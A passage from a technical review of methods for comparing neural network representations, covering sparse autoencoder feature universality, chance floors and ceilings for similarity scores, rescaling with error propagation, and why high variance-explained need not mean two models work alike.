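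Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, took this approach with Pythia-160M and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture but the same tokenizer and training text. For each Pythia feature, they found the feature in the other model whose strength correlated most with it over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74 with Mamba, 0.76 with a retrained Pythia, and 0.81 with new SAEs trained on the same Pythia. Changing only the SAE thus lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.81, retraining the model lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.02.

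The last step may be too small. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE of the same size on each layer, and Mamba has 24 layers while Pythia has 12. A Pythia feature therefore had twice as many candidate partners in Mamba as in the other Pythia, which tends to raise the highest correlation. The features with correlations near 1 were also mostly simple ones that fire on a single token, while more complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

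Ognev and colleagues found a much larger gap between their four models, which come from different developers and have different tokenizers. They matched the features of separately trained SAEs in a similar way and found a median correlation of 0.45 across models, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained on Qwen3. The cross-model value is 58% of the same-model value, whereas for Pythia and Mamba it is 91%. The same-model values are similar in both cases, which suggests that differences between the language models, rather than unstable SAEs, explain most of the contrast.

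Cross-model results can also exceed this reference. In SharedSAE, the median correlation between two models' values for the same feature was 0.785 when each model's features were selected from its own code, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs on one model. Separate SAEs can divide the same activations into features in different ways, and joint training makes them use the same division. The margin is small, and the 0.77 comes from a single pair of SAEs on a single model.

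A larger pool of candidates can also raise a cross-model rate above the reference. On Pythia-160M, a second SAE contained 42% of the first one's features, but when Paulo and Belrose compared each SAE with eight others, about 65% of its features appeared in at least one of them. A source model with a much larger dictionary, or with several SAEs, could therefore exceed 42% without being more similar to Pythia than Pythia is to itself. The dictionaries should be the same size in both comparisons.

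### Why subspaces have a higher ceiling

The Qwen3 SAEs had nearly identical reconstruction scores even though their features matched imperfectly. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they estimated how often the others had a matching decoder vector, defined as one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% had a match in at most 5%.

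The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction. Because they fire less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features hardly changed explained variance, while removing the stable ones lowered it much more. The unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also captured another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. SAEs trained with different seeds therefore seem to describe roughly the same subspace with different sets of features.

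A small example shows how far apart the two kinds of agreement can be. Suppose one SAE has four features along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and another has features along these directions:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no feature has a match at the 0.7 threshold. But both sets span the same space, so their subspace overlap is 100%.

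Subspace agreement cannot be lower than feature agreement in this sense. If a feature has a cosine of c with some feature in the other set, projecting it onto that set's span keeps at least a fraction c² of its squared length, because the other features in the set cannot reduce this fraction.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial 32-dimensional data where they knew the true features. Of 100 features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in the same plane. SAEs trained from different seeds almost always recovered the 80, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces most of the unstable features in real models.

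Lim and colleagues found that features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more stable than isolated ones, which fits this account less well. They had expected such features to be unstable, because a crowded region leaves more freedom to choose different directions. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had correlations of at most 0.03. This suggests that crowded features don't find matches merely because some neighbour is close enough.

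Comparing subspaces raises the floor as well as the ceiling. A random subspace with r of d dimensions captures, on average, r/d of the squared length of any set of directions. By one measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 occupied about 60% of the available dimensions, so a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length. A full dictionary usually has many more features than the activations have dimensions and spans the entire space, so any two such SAEs have an overlap of 1. A perfect score is then uninformative, as it is for a linear map from a model to itself.

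Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this problem by comparing how features are arranged. They pair features from two models by their activations, then measure whether the paired decoder vectors are arranged similarly, ignoring overall rotation. In the middle layers of several model pairs, the similarity was well above that of randomly paired features. They first discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or shared no top token. This raised the scores, so the result describes only the remaining features.

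Using a similar measure, Ognev and colleagues found a similarity of 0.34 between the decoder vectors of their four models, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs. So features that fire together across models can still have quite different geometric relations to one another.

The right reference depends on what one wants to transfer. A written description of a feature can be reused in another model only if that feature exists there, so the reference should be the same-model match rate. For predicting activations, a shared subspace is enough, because a linear map can recombine its directions. In the four-dimensional example, such a map would be perfect, but an activation that needs only one feature in the first SAE would need all four in the second, and no description of a single feature would carry over.

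## Chance-level scores, and placing a score between floor and ceiling

The floor affects how to read a score as much as the ceiling does. If the ceiling is 0.70, a score of 0.60 is 86% of the way from floor to ceiling when the floor is 0, but only halfway when the floor is 0.50.

### Four kinds of floor

One estimates a floor by removing something from the comparison and recomputing the score. The more of the original comparison that remains, the higher the floor tends to be, and the more informative a score above it is.

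| Floor | What the comparison keeps | What a higher score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Both models' activations, matched to the wrong inputs | The models respond to the same inputs in related ways |
| Random activations | Only the mean and covariance of the activations | The score depends on more than the mean and covariance |
| Untrained network | The input and the architecture | Training contributed to the score |
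| Input alone | The text or pixels, without a source model | The source adds something to what the predictor gets from the input |

Shuffling is the easiest of these, and its expected mutual nearest-neighbour score can be calculated directly. Each of n inputs has n − 1 possible neighbours. If the two models' lists of k neighbours are unrelated, an entry in one list appears in the other with probability k/(n − 1), which is also the expected score. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is 0.0098.

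Shuffling the pairs removes the relationship a map could fit, so ordinary least squares only adds fitting error. By the earlier formula for limited data, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) would average −0.26 with 2,048 source entries and 10,000 training pairs. A strong ridge penalty would bring it close to 0. Almost any real comparison scores above this floor, so the stricter floors are more informative for an FVE.

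Some scores, such as the reconstruction score of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), do not depend on the pairing, so shuffling cannot lower them. For these scores, the right check is a comparison with random vectors that have the same mean and covariance, as in McCann's toy model.

An untrained network has random weights, but its activations still depend on the input. They differ between the tokens "cat" and "dog", so a map can use them to predict whatever part of the target depends on the current token. If that part made up half of the target's variance, an untrained source could reach an FVE of 0.5. A shuffled baseline would not measure this, because shuffling also breaks the link between the source and the input. For a fair comparison, the untrained network should have the trained source's architecture, and its map should have the same number of training pairs.

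The strictest floor is the score reached by predicting the target from the input itself, without the source. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) measure such a floor in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description. One version for the language model Qwen3-8B reads the activations at 12 consecutive positions and rebuilds the last one with an FVE of about 0.8. But on average its descriptions copied a run of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained the second model to rebuild the activation from only the last 12 tokens of text, which gave an FVE of 0.64. The full method left about 0.20 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.36 for this floor, a reduction of about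 44%.

An input-only floor depends on how powerful the predictor is. Both parts of these autoencoders start from Qwen3-8B's weights, so the second model can process text as Qwen3-8B does. Given the whole text instead of 12 tokens, it could in principle repeat the target's computation and score 1, which would leave no room above the floor. When the score comes from a linear map between two language models, a linear map from the identities of the last few tokens is a more suitable floor.

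Stricter floors are sometimes no higher than the loosest one. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) described the similarities among 22,248 object images with 50 non-negative dimensions for each of 162 vision models. They then used squared cosines to measure how well each dimension matched its best partner in every other model. Even unrelated lists of positive numbers have a positive cosine, and for independent values from an exponential distribution, the squared cosine is about 0.25. Mahner and colleagues therefore shuffled the images to estimate chance agreement and rescaled the scores so that chance is 0.

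On the adjusted scale, random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near the floor. Scores for the dimensions of the 162 models ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Independent runs on the same model had a median agreement of 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached 64% of that ceiling. Since raw pixels and untrained networks scored so low, training must account for nearly all of the agreement between models. However, 0.54 is the highest of 8,100 values and does not represent the typical dimension.

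### How width and layer search raise the floor

The floor can differ between pairs of models, which can create a false trend. Ordinary centred kernel alignment (CKA) between unrelated activations increases with the number of units, and larger models usually have more units. Gröger and colleagues checked the effect on real networks by comparing vision models of different widths from the same family on the same 1,024 images. The score required to exceed chance rose with the models' combined width, with a correlation of 0.88. The nearest-neighbour floor, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

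Searching through layers also raises the floor. Many studies compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest, and the highest of many chance scores exceeds their average. If M chance scores are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is somewhat below

μ + σ√(2 ln M)

Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller. Gröger and colleagues also proved an upper limit of μ + 3σ√(ln M), which holds without independence.

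How much the search raises the chance level depends on σ. For nearest-neighbour scores with k = 10 and n = 1,024, σ is only about 0.001 if we treat the inputs as independent. Searching all 768 layer pairs between a 24-layer and a 32-layer model would then raise the chance level from 0.010 to about 0.013. The increase is larger for measures whose chance scores vary more.

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and layer search together by repeating the entire analysis on shuffled data:

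1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for one model, using the same order for all its layers, and compute a new maximum.
3. Repeat the second step at least 200 times.
4. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the maxima exceed, counting the original one.
5. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

Correcting the score for each pair of layers and then taking the maximum is not enough. In simulations with unrelated models, scores corrected this way still rose with depth.

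The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable when the models are unrelated. Several frames from one video would violate this assumption, because they resemble one another in almost any model. The shuffle then has to preserve the groups, for example by exchanging whole videos.

### Which claims of convergence survived

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they correlated the score with the capability of the language model:

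| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (smaller set of models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After the correction, all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both global and local measures. The correction removed much of the trend in the global measures, but not the evidence that vision and language models are similar. Gröger and colleagues conclude that better models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. The evidence against a global trend is strongest for debiased CKA, since linear CKA still has a correlation of 0.45.

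Koepke and colleagues dispute how local the surviving agreement is. In a set of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and some are included only because the set has nothing more similar. To test finer distinctions, they kept the 1,024 items as queries but drew the neighbours from a much larger collection, or gallery. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, increasing the gallery from 1,024 items to 15 million reduced the score from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. With a large gallery, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that mentions the same type of car.

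The score does not have to fall sharply in a large gallery. Pairs of models for the same modality, such as two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with galleries of one million and 15 million items. The score between vision and language models also stayed stable when k was fixed at 1% of the gallery size. Their representations therefore seem to match on broad groups of similar items but much less on the order within those groups.

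The trend with capability also depends on whether k is fixed or scales with the gallery. With a gallery of one million items, more capable language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did when k was 1% of the gallery. When Koepke and colleagues measured capability with reasoning and knowledge tests, they also found that recent language models no longer followed the earlier trend on the original 1,024 items.

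Better captions can restore the trend. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared the vision model DINOv3 with 21 language models. The correlation between the language models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and their agreement with DINOv3 was 0.46 on the Wikipedia items and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of images with long, detailed captions. It was still 0.59 on DOCCI after a language model had shortened the captions to about a tenth of their length. Accuracy on mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with agreement on DOCCI, so the trend seems to reflect knowledge about the world more than general ability. The comparison used the coarse neighbourhoods of a 1,024-item gallery.

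Short captions may also explain part of the drop in large galleries, because they cannot single out one image among thousands of similar ones. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words and stayed below the agreement between vision models.

On the same images, the vision–language scores were 83% to 92% of the vision models' level in CKA, but only 51% to 58% in the correlation between representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs). CKA mostly weights the few directions with the largest variance, where the two kinds of model agree best. The RDM correlation used here compares the rank order of all the distances, including many small differences.

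### Rescaling a score

A simple way to place a score between its two limits is

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

which is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling. The corrected score of Gröger and colleagues has this form, with τ as the floor and the measure's maximum of 1 as the ceiling. Replacing that 1 with a score that comparable systems actually reach makes the result easier to interpret.

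Herbst and colleagues provide such references for the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with k = 10 and 1,024 items. On Wikipedia items, DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.143 at their best pair of layers. Two vision models reached 0.538, and two language models reached about 0.5. With a floor of 0.01 and a same-modality reference of 0.5,

(0.143 − 0.01) / (0.5 − 0.01) = 0.27

On COCO and DOCCI, separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3, which is about 60% of the way from the floor to 0.5. Huh and colleagues reported 0.16, which is 31% of the way.

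Changing the dataset can roughly double the rescaled score. Some of the difference could come from the choice of models, since the best pairs on COCO and DOCCI used language models specialised in text embedding. But scores also change when the models stay the same. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions together, scored 0.199 on the Wikipedia items and 0.317 on COCO. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, another jointly trained model, scored 0.224 and 0.407 on the same two datasets.

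Jointly trained models can therefore serve as a second reference that takes the captions into account. Here the reference is Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, the best of the three that Herbst and colleagues tested:

| Dataset | Separately trained models | Jointly trained reference | Share of same-modality reference | Share of jointly trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.143 | 0.224 | 27% | 62% |
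| COCO | Just above 0.3 | 0.407 | About 60% | About 73% |
| DOCCI | Just above 0.3 | 0.445 | About 60% | About 67% |

Measured against this reference, the three datasets look much more alike. Most of the difference between them seems to come from how much agreement their captions allow, and the short, noisy Wikipedia captions allow little. The score of 0.16 is about 70% of the way to the jointly trained reference, so it is weaker evidence of a deep difference between vision and language models than it first appears.

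Neither reference is a true ceiling. The same-modality scores benefit from a shared input, as in Kutlu's comparison of language models, so a vision model and a language model may not be able to reach 0.5. The jointly trained reference could be too low, because a better model might extract more from the same captions. On COCO and DOCCI, some separately trained pairs score higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, the third jointly trained model.

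The percentages also apply only to a gallery of this size. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B score 0.135 with 1,024 items, which is about 26% of the way from chance to a reference of 0.5. With 15 million items, they score 0.008, which is only 1% to 2% of the same-modality scores that Koepke and colleagues found in large galleries. Dividing by the chance level would make the score in the larger gallery look stronger, since 0.135 is 14 times chance and 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. Testing a jointly trained model on the same large gallery would help show how much of the drop comes from the captions.

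### When subtracting the floor misleads

Subtracting the floor is justified if chance matches occur only among neighbours that don't already match for real reasons. Suppose a share s of each item's neighbours match for real reasons and the rest match at the chance rate f. The score is then s + (1 − s)f, and with a ceiling of 1 the rescaled score is s.

CKA works the same way in a simple case. Suppose two models have d units each, and every unit has a correlation of ρ with its counterpart and none with any other unit. The true CKA is ρ². With n inputs, the ordinary estimate is approximately

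(ρ² + d/n) / (1 + d/n)

For n = d and ρ² = 0.25, this gives 0.625. Unrelated models would score 0.5, and (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) recovers the true ρ² of 0.25. Subtracting 0.5 without dividing would give 0.125, which is too small.

In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained Pythia language models to arrange 627 sentences the way people's brain responses to those sentences are arranged. The training raised CKA with the brain data from 0.095 to 0.337, against a ceiling of 0.54 set by the reliability of the brain data. But when he destroyed the match between sentences and brain responses in the training targets, CKA still reached 0.31.

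A likely explanation is that training spread the activations over more directions, which raises CKA even when the model's activations don't correspond to the target. A model that placed all 627 sentences equally far from one another would have a CKA of √(128/626), or 0.45, with any target that varied equally in 128 directions. The brain data had 128 dimensions, but real data vary more in some directions than others, which lowers this value.

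The experiment offers several possible floors, and they lead to very different conclusions:

| Floor | Value | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without the brain objective | 0.095 | 54% |
| Shuffled brain data compared with the real brain data | 0.20 | 40% |
| Language model trained on targets without the correspondence | 0.31 | 12% |

Rahbar recommends computing the second value before training, because it is approximately k/n, where k is the number of target dimensions and n is the number of sentences. It is useful as an early warning, but it would have been too low here because it omits the effect of training on the model. The third floor is the fairest because its model went through the same training.

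Even so, 12% may not be the share of the attainable agreement that comes from the brain data. The subtraction is valid only if training on the real targets produced the same general spreading as training on the destroyed ones, plus something specific to the brain. If the real targets produced less spreading, the difference of 0.03 would understate the brain-specific part. But the rise from 0.095 to 0.337 is poor evidence of brain-like structure, because nearly all of it also occurs without the correspondence.

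The objection therefore applies most strongly when the floor comes from a different model, whether retrained or untrained, since the two models may differ in more than the structure of interest. It applies less when the floor comes from shuffling the pairs of a finished comparison, because shuffling leaves each model's activations unchanged. Debiased CKA is an alternative to subtracting the floor. Reporting the raw score, floor and ceiling next to the rescaled score lets readers choose another floor.

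### Uncertainty in the rescaled score

The score, floor and ceiling are all estimates, so their errors carry over to the result. Take a score of 0.60 ± 0.02 and a ceiling of 0.70 ± 0.05, with a floor of 0. The ratio is 0.86. Its relative error, if the two errors are independent, is approximately

√[(0.02/0.60)² + (0.05/0.70)²] = 0.079

and 7.9% of 0.86 gives 0.86 ± 0.07. Most of this comes from the ceiling. Halving the score's error would only reduce the ± 0.07 to ± 0.06, while halving the ceiling's error would reduce it to ± 0.04. Researchers who have measured the score on thousands of inputs but the ceiling on only two retrained copies would gain more from training another copy than from adding inputs.

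When the floor f is not 0, its error matters too. With s for the score, c for the ceiling, R for the rescaled score, and σ for each standard error, the approximate result for independent errors is

σ_R = √[σ_s² + R²σ_c² + (1 − R)²σ_f²] / (c − f)

Including a floor of 0.10 ± 0.02 in the example gives 0.83 ± 0.08. The floor's error has little effect here because R is close to 1, but it would have more effect on a low score. The result's error also grows quickly as the floor approaches the ceiling. With a floor of 0.50 ± 0.02, the result would be 0.50 ± 0.17.

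The errors are often correlated, because an unusually easy set of test inputs can raise both the score and the ceiling. These errors partly cancel in the ratio. With a correlation of 0.5, the first example would be 0.86 ± 0.05. The simplest way to account for this is to draw several sets of inputs, compute the score, floor and ceiling on each, and see how much the rescaled score varies. For nearest-neighbour scores, no input should appear twice in a set, since its copies would be neighbours in any model. The sets should also be the same size, since the score depends on gallery size.

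This procedure covers only sampling error. Herbst and colleagues drew three samples each from COCO and DOCCI, and the scores of the jointly trained models varied with a standard deviation of at most 0.006. An error of that size in a score changes its share of the same-modality reference by about one percentage point. On the Wikipedia items, using the jointly trained reference instead raises the share from 27% to 62%. When it is unclear which reference is right, reporting both percentages is more honest than reporting one with a small margin of error, just as it is better to report an interval when only a lower bound on a noise ceiling is known.

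## Whether a score near the ceiling shows that two models work alike

A source model can score near the ceiling and still fail to reconstruct the part of the target's activations that determines the target's behaviour. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) weights each direction of those activations by its variance, but the target's later layers may depend heavily on directions with very little variance.

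### Why variance and function can come apart

Suppose a target has two independent entries, a with variance 99 and b with variance 1, and the model answers "yes" whenever b is above its mean. A map that predicts a perfectly but always predicts the mean for b has an FVE of 0.99, but the answers computed from its predictions are the same for every input. Another map, which predicts b perfectly but explains only half of a's variance, gets every answer right with an FVE of 0.505.

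More generally, let Σ be the covariance of the target's activations and E the covariance of the map's errors. If a later layer computes a weighted sum w·y of the activation y, then

FVE = 1 − trace(E) / trace(Σ)

share of the output's variance explained = 1 − wᵀEw / wᵀΣw

The first formula adds up the errors in all directions, while the second counts only errors that change the output.

Training can produce this kind of imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two yes-or-no properties of its input, one linear and the other highly nonlinear. The network got both right on held-out examples, but in the last layer before the outputs, the linear property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for only about 5%. A reconstruction that captured everything except the nonlinear property would have an FVE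 of about 0.95.

Comparisons of representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs) have the same weakness. By that measure, networks trained on both properties looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) also reports that RDM comparisons often miss low-variance dimensions. In its object data, the low-variance dimensions described fine-grained properties such as being fluffy or orange, while the high-variance ones described broad categories such as food and animals.

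Retrained copies do not solve the problem, because two networks can compute the same function using units that predict each other poorly. For example, two networks might both compute whether exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. The first has units for "a without b" and "b without a", and adds their outputs. The second has units for "at least one" and "both", and subtracts the output of the "both" unit from that of the "at least one" unit.

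| a, b | First network's units | Second network's units | Exactly one on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | No |

If the four inputs are equally common, no map from the second network to the first can have an FVE above 1/3, because the second network's units have the same values for two inputs that the first network distinguishes. But the second network solves the task, and the two units predicted by the best map always add up to the right answer. A linear map from the raw inputs a and b has an FVE of 2/3, twice as high, even though its two predicted units add up to 0.5 whatever the answer is.

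Lampinen and colleagues also found that networks trained on several hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained only on easier tasks with the same inputs. They therefore warn against treating the agreement between individuals as a noise ceiling, because some of the disagreement may be important to how each individual solves the task.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found the same pattern in simpler networks, which had no nonlinearities. How well one network linearly predicted another depended mostly on which type of solution each had learned, and much less on whether they computed the same function. If the predicting network's hidden layer keeps every direction of the input, a linear map can reconstruct the hidden layer of any other network without nonlinearities from it. If it keeps only the directions its task needs,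 it is a poor predictor of a layer that keeps every direction, even when both networks compute the same function.

### Putting a reconstruction back into the model

To test function directly, one can replace a layer's activations with the reconstruction and let the model continue from there. Ognev and colleagues report the share of next-token loss recovered,

loss recovered = (L_mean − L_rec) / (L_mean − L_clean)

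where L_clean is the model's normal loss, L_rec is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_mean is its loss when the layer's mean activation replaces every activation. A value of 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means that it is no better than the mean.

The shared dictionary, SharedSAE, recovered 0.957 of the loss on average when it reconstructed each model's activations from that same model's activations. Dedicated sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered 0.963. The corresponding fractions of variance explained (FVE) were much lower, at 0.803 and 0.831, which suggests that much of the unexplained variance has little effect on next-token prediction.

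Loss recovered is a lenient measure, however, because its baseline is the very high loss that results from replacing a whole layer with its mean. If the normal loss were 3 and the loss with the mean were 10, a value of 0.957 would correspond to a loss of 3.30, and 0.963 to a loss of 3.26. Ognev and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with the original activations and with the reconstructed activations. It averaged 0.330 for the shared dictionary, 20% higher than the 0.274 for the dedicated SAEs.

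Their results for Gemma-3 show that FVE can be a poor measure of function. Two other shared dictionaries, made with SPARC and crosscoders, had nearly the same FVE on this model (0.251 and 0.233), but the SPARC dictionary recovered 0.325 of the loss and the crosscoder dictionary recovered 0.729.

None of these tests used one model's activations to run another. To compare models, Ognev and colleagues scored each feature of the shared dictionary on how it relates to each model's input and output. Between pairs of models, the input scores correlated at 0.52 on average and the output scores at 0.48. The same feature therefore tends to play a related role in different models, but Ognev and colleagues call the functional alignment partial.

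### A close map that did not help

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, inserted mapped activations from one model into another. They scaled the target activations to length 1, then fitted a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of Pythia-410M. The predicted and actual activations had an average cosine of about 0.97 and an FVE of about 0.88. The FVE is the better guide because a large mean activation can raise the cosine.

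Both models then read 396 questions that take several steps of reasoning, and Zhang and Xin counted how often the larger model's output contained the correct answer:

| Activations at layer 16 of the larger model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own | 8.8% |
| Its own plus a small multiple of the mapped ones | 9.3% |
| Mapped ones only, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Mapped ones only, taken from a different question | 0.6% |
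| Random vectors of the usual length | 0% |

Adding the mapped activations raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 1.3. This is weak evidence that the models work differently, because both models received the same question and the smaller model's activations may have held no useful information that the larger model lacked.

The replacement result is more informative. When Zhang and Xin put the larger model's own activations back by the same method, accuracy stayed at 8.8%, so the method itself does not lower accuracy. But the mapped activations did barely better than activations from the wrong question, probably because the fit minimised total squared error, which gives no extra weight to the directions the larger model uses. Zhang and Xin suggest training such maps to improve the receiving model's performance instead.

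The test covered only one pair of models, one layer in each, one type of task and one linear map. The larger model had not been trained to use another model's activations, and it was weak at the task, with a normal accuracy below 10%. A stronger model or an easier task might give a different result.

### Carrying a tool from one model to another

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, had more success with a less demanding test. For all 110 ordered pairs of 11 language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, they found a useful direction in one model's activations, transferred it to the other model with a linear map, and measured how well it worked there.

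One of their tools is a correctness direction, which is the average difference, over 50 questions, between a model's activation for the correct answer and its mean activation for the wrong ones. To answer a new multiple-choice question, one picks the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction. Another tool, a sentiment probe, separates positive from negative film reviews in a similar way. The tools carried over from the source model used only that model's labels.

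For the correctness direction, the measure of success is

recovery = (accuracy with the carried tool − accuracy without a tool) / (accuracy with the target's own tool − accuracy without a tool)

Suppose a model scores 60% without a tool, 80% with its own tool and 75% with one carried over from another model. The carried tool provides 15 of the 20 points that the model's own tool adds, so recovery is 75%. The target's own tool serves as a behavioural ceiling, but only as a reference point, because a carried tool can work better and push recovery above 100%.

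Recovery depended heavily on the texts used to fit the map:

| Texts used to fit the map | ARC (science questions) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Sentiment accuracy compared with the target's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 16% | 77% | 7.8 points lower |
| The same, plus unlabelled texts like those the tool reads | 88% | 98% | 0.2 points higher |
| Mathematical word problems only | −66% | 15% | 32.0 points lower |

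The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but without answers. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, so these 600 gave the map no examples of how the two models represent that kind of input.

Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score. Their maps use a ridge penalty, which removes most of the weight along source directions where the fitting texts vary little. Write the tool as a vector δ, multiply its component along each direction by the share of the weight that the penalty leaves there, and call the result δ′. The coverage is

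c = ‖δ′‖ / ‖δ‖

The value of c is close to 1 if the fitting texts vary strongly along the tool's directions, and 0 if they do not vary along them at all. For example, if the tool has two equal components and the map keeps 0.99 of one and 0.10 of the other, c is about 0.70.

They also proved that coverage limits the error. If the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus independent noise, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the target's own satisfies

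sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the tool and the pair of models. In the example, with κ = 1, the angle can be at most about 45 degrees. Computing the coverage takes no labels from the target, and it tracked recovery well. Over all pairs, maps and random seeds, the rank correlation was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. Adding the task texts raised the coverage for ARC from 0.58 to 0.83.

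At the middle layer, a map fitted on one of the nine domains had an average reconstruction FVE of 0.48 on new questions from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A map fitted on all nine reached 0.47. The correctness and sentiment tools read a later layer, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a tool can work almost perfectly through a map that leaves about half the variance unexplained.

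Armstrong and colleagues tested whether the unlabelled task texts alone were enough to find the tool in the target, using the main direction of variation among the target's activations on those texts. This direction's recovery was −14% on ARC, so the source contributed nearly everything there. On TruthfulQA it was 86%, so much less of the result can be attributed to the map. In either case, the correctness and sentiment tools only read activations, and a direction that indicates which answer is correct is not necessarily one that the target uses to choose its answer.

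### How often the best-scoring model is the right one

Model-recovery tests use a known network to produce the target data, then check whether that network scores best among the candidates. It would if high scores identified models that work alike.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, compared six vision networks with very different designs. They tested whether a copy of each network, trained from a different seed, predicted the original's activations better than the five other designs did. (For one design, the copy had identical weights.) With linear regression on 3,200 images of synthetic objects, the copy had the highest median score at most layers, but not at several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S.

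For example, CORnet-S sometimes predicted ResNet18 better than a retrained ResNet18 did. CORnet-S has recurrent connections and ResNet18 has none, so someone who trusted the score would have wrongly concluded that the target was recurrent. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) always ranked the right architecture first, though sometimes only narrowly.

The task became harder when the exact design was not among the candidates and the question was only whether the target used convolution or attention. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers on three targets. CKA showed no significant difference between the two families at 15 of the target layers, and regression showed none at 10 layers. Natural images and images of objects distinguished the designs better than textures and noise did.

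In their comparison with real brains, AlexNet predicted recordings from monkeys' visual cortex about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. If the score between two AlexNets were the ceiling, AlexNet would count as a nearly complete model of the monkey's visual cortex, which is another reason to be cautious about using copies of a model as a reference.

In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision models to predict 4.5 million human judgements of which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then used each fitted model to generate artificial judgements as noisy as people's. Finally, they fitted all 20 models to these artificial judgements from scratch and checked which model best predicted new ones.

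With a few thousand judgements, the model that had generated the data matched them best less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. This figure was still below 50% with 100,000 judgements and below 80% with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, because one version of CLIP was often the best match when another model had generated the data. Giving every model the same number of features did not help. Models whose geometry changed most during fitting were especially hard to identify.

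Restricting the transformation made the right model easier to identify but the predictions less accurate. On the real human data, several models came close to the noise ceiling with the most flexible transformation, and none was significantly better than all the others. At least for these models, a score near the ceiling was little help in identifying which one was most like people.

These percentages do not apply directly to comparisons between two networks. A choice among three pictures contains far less information than a vector of activations, and networks have practically no trial-to-trial noise. The tests were, however, easier than real ones in one respect, because the true model was always among the candidates.

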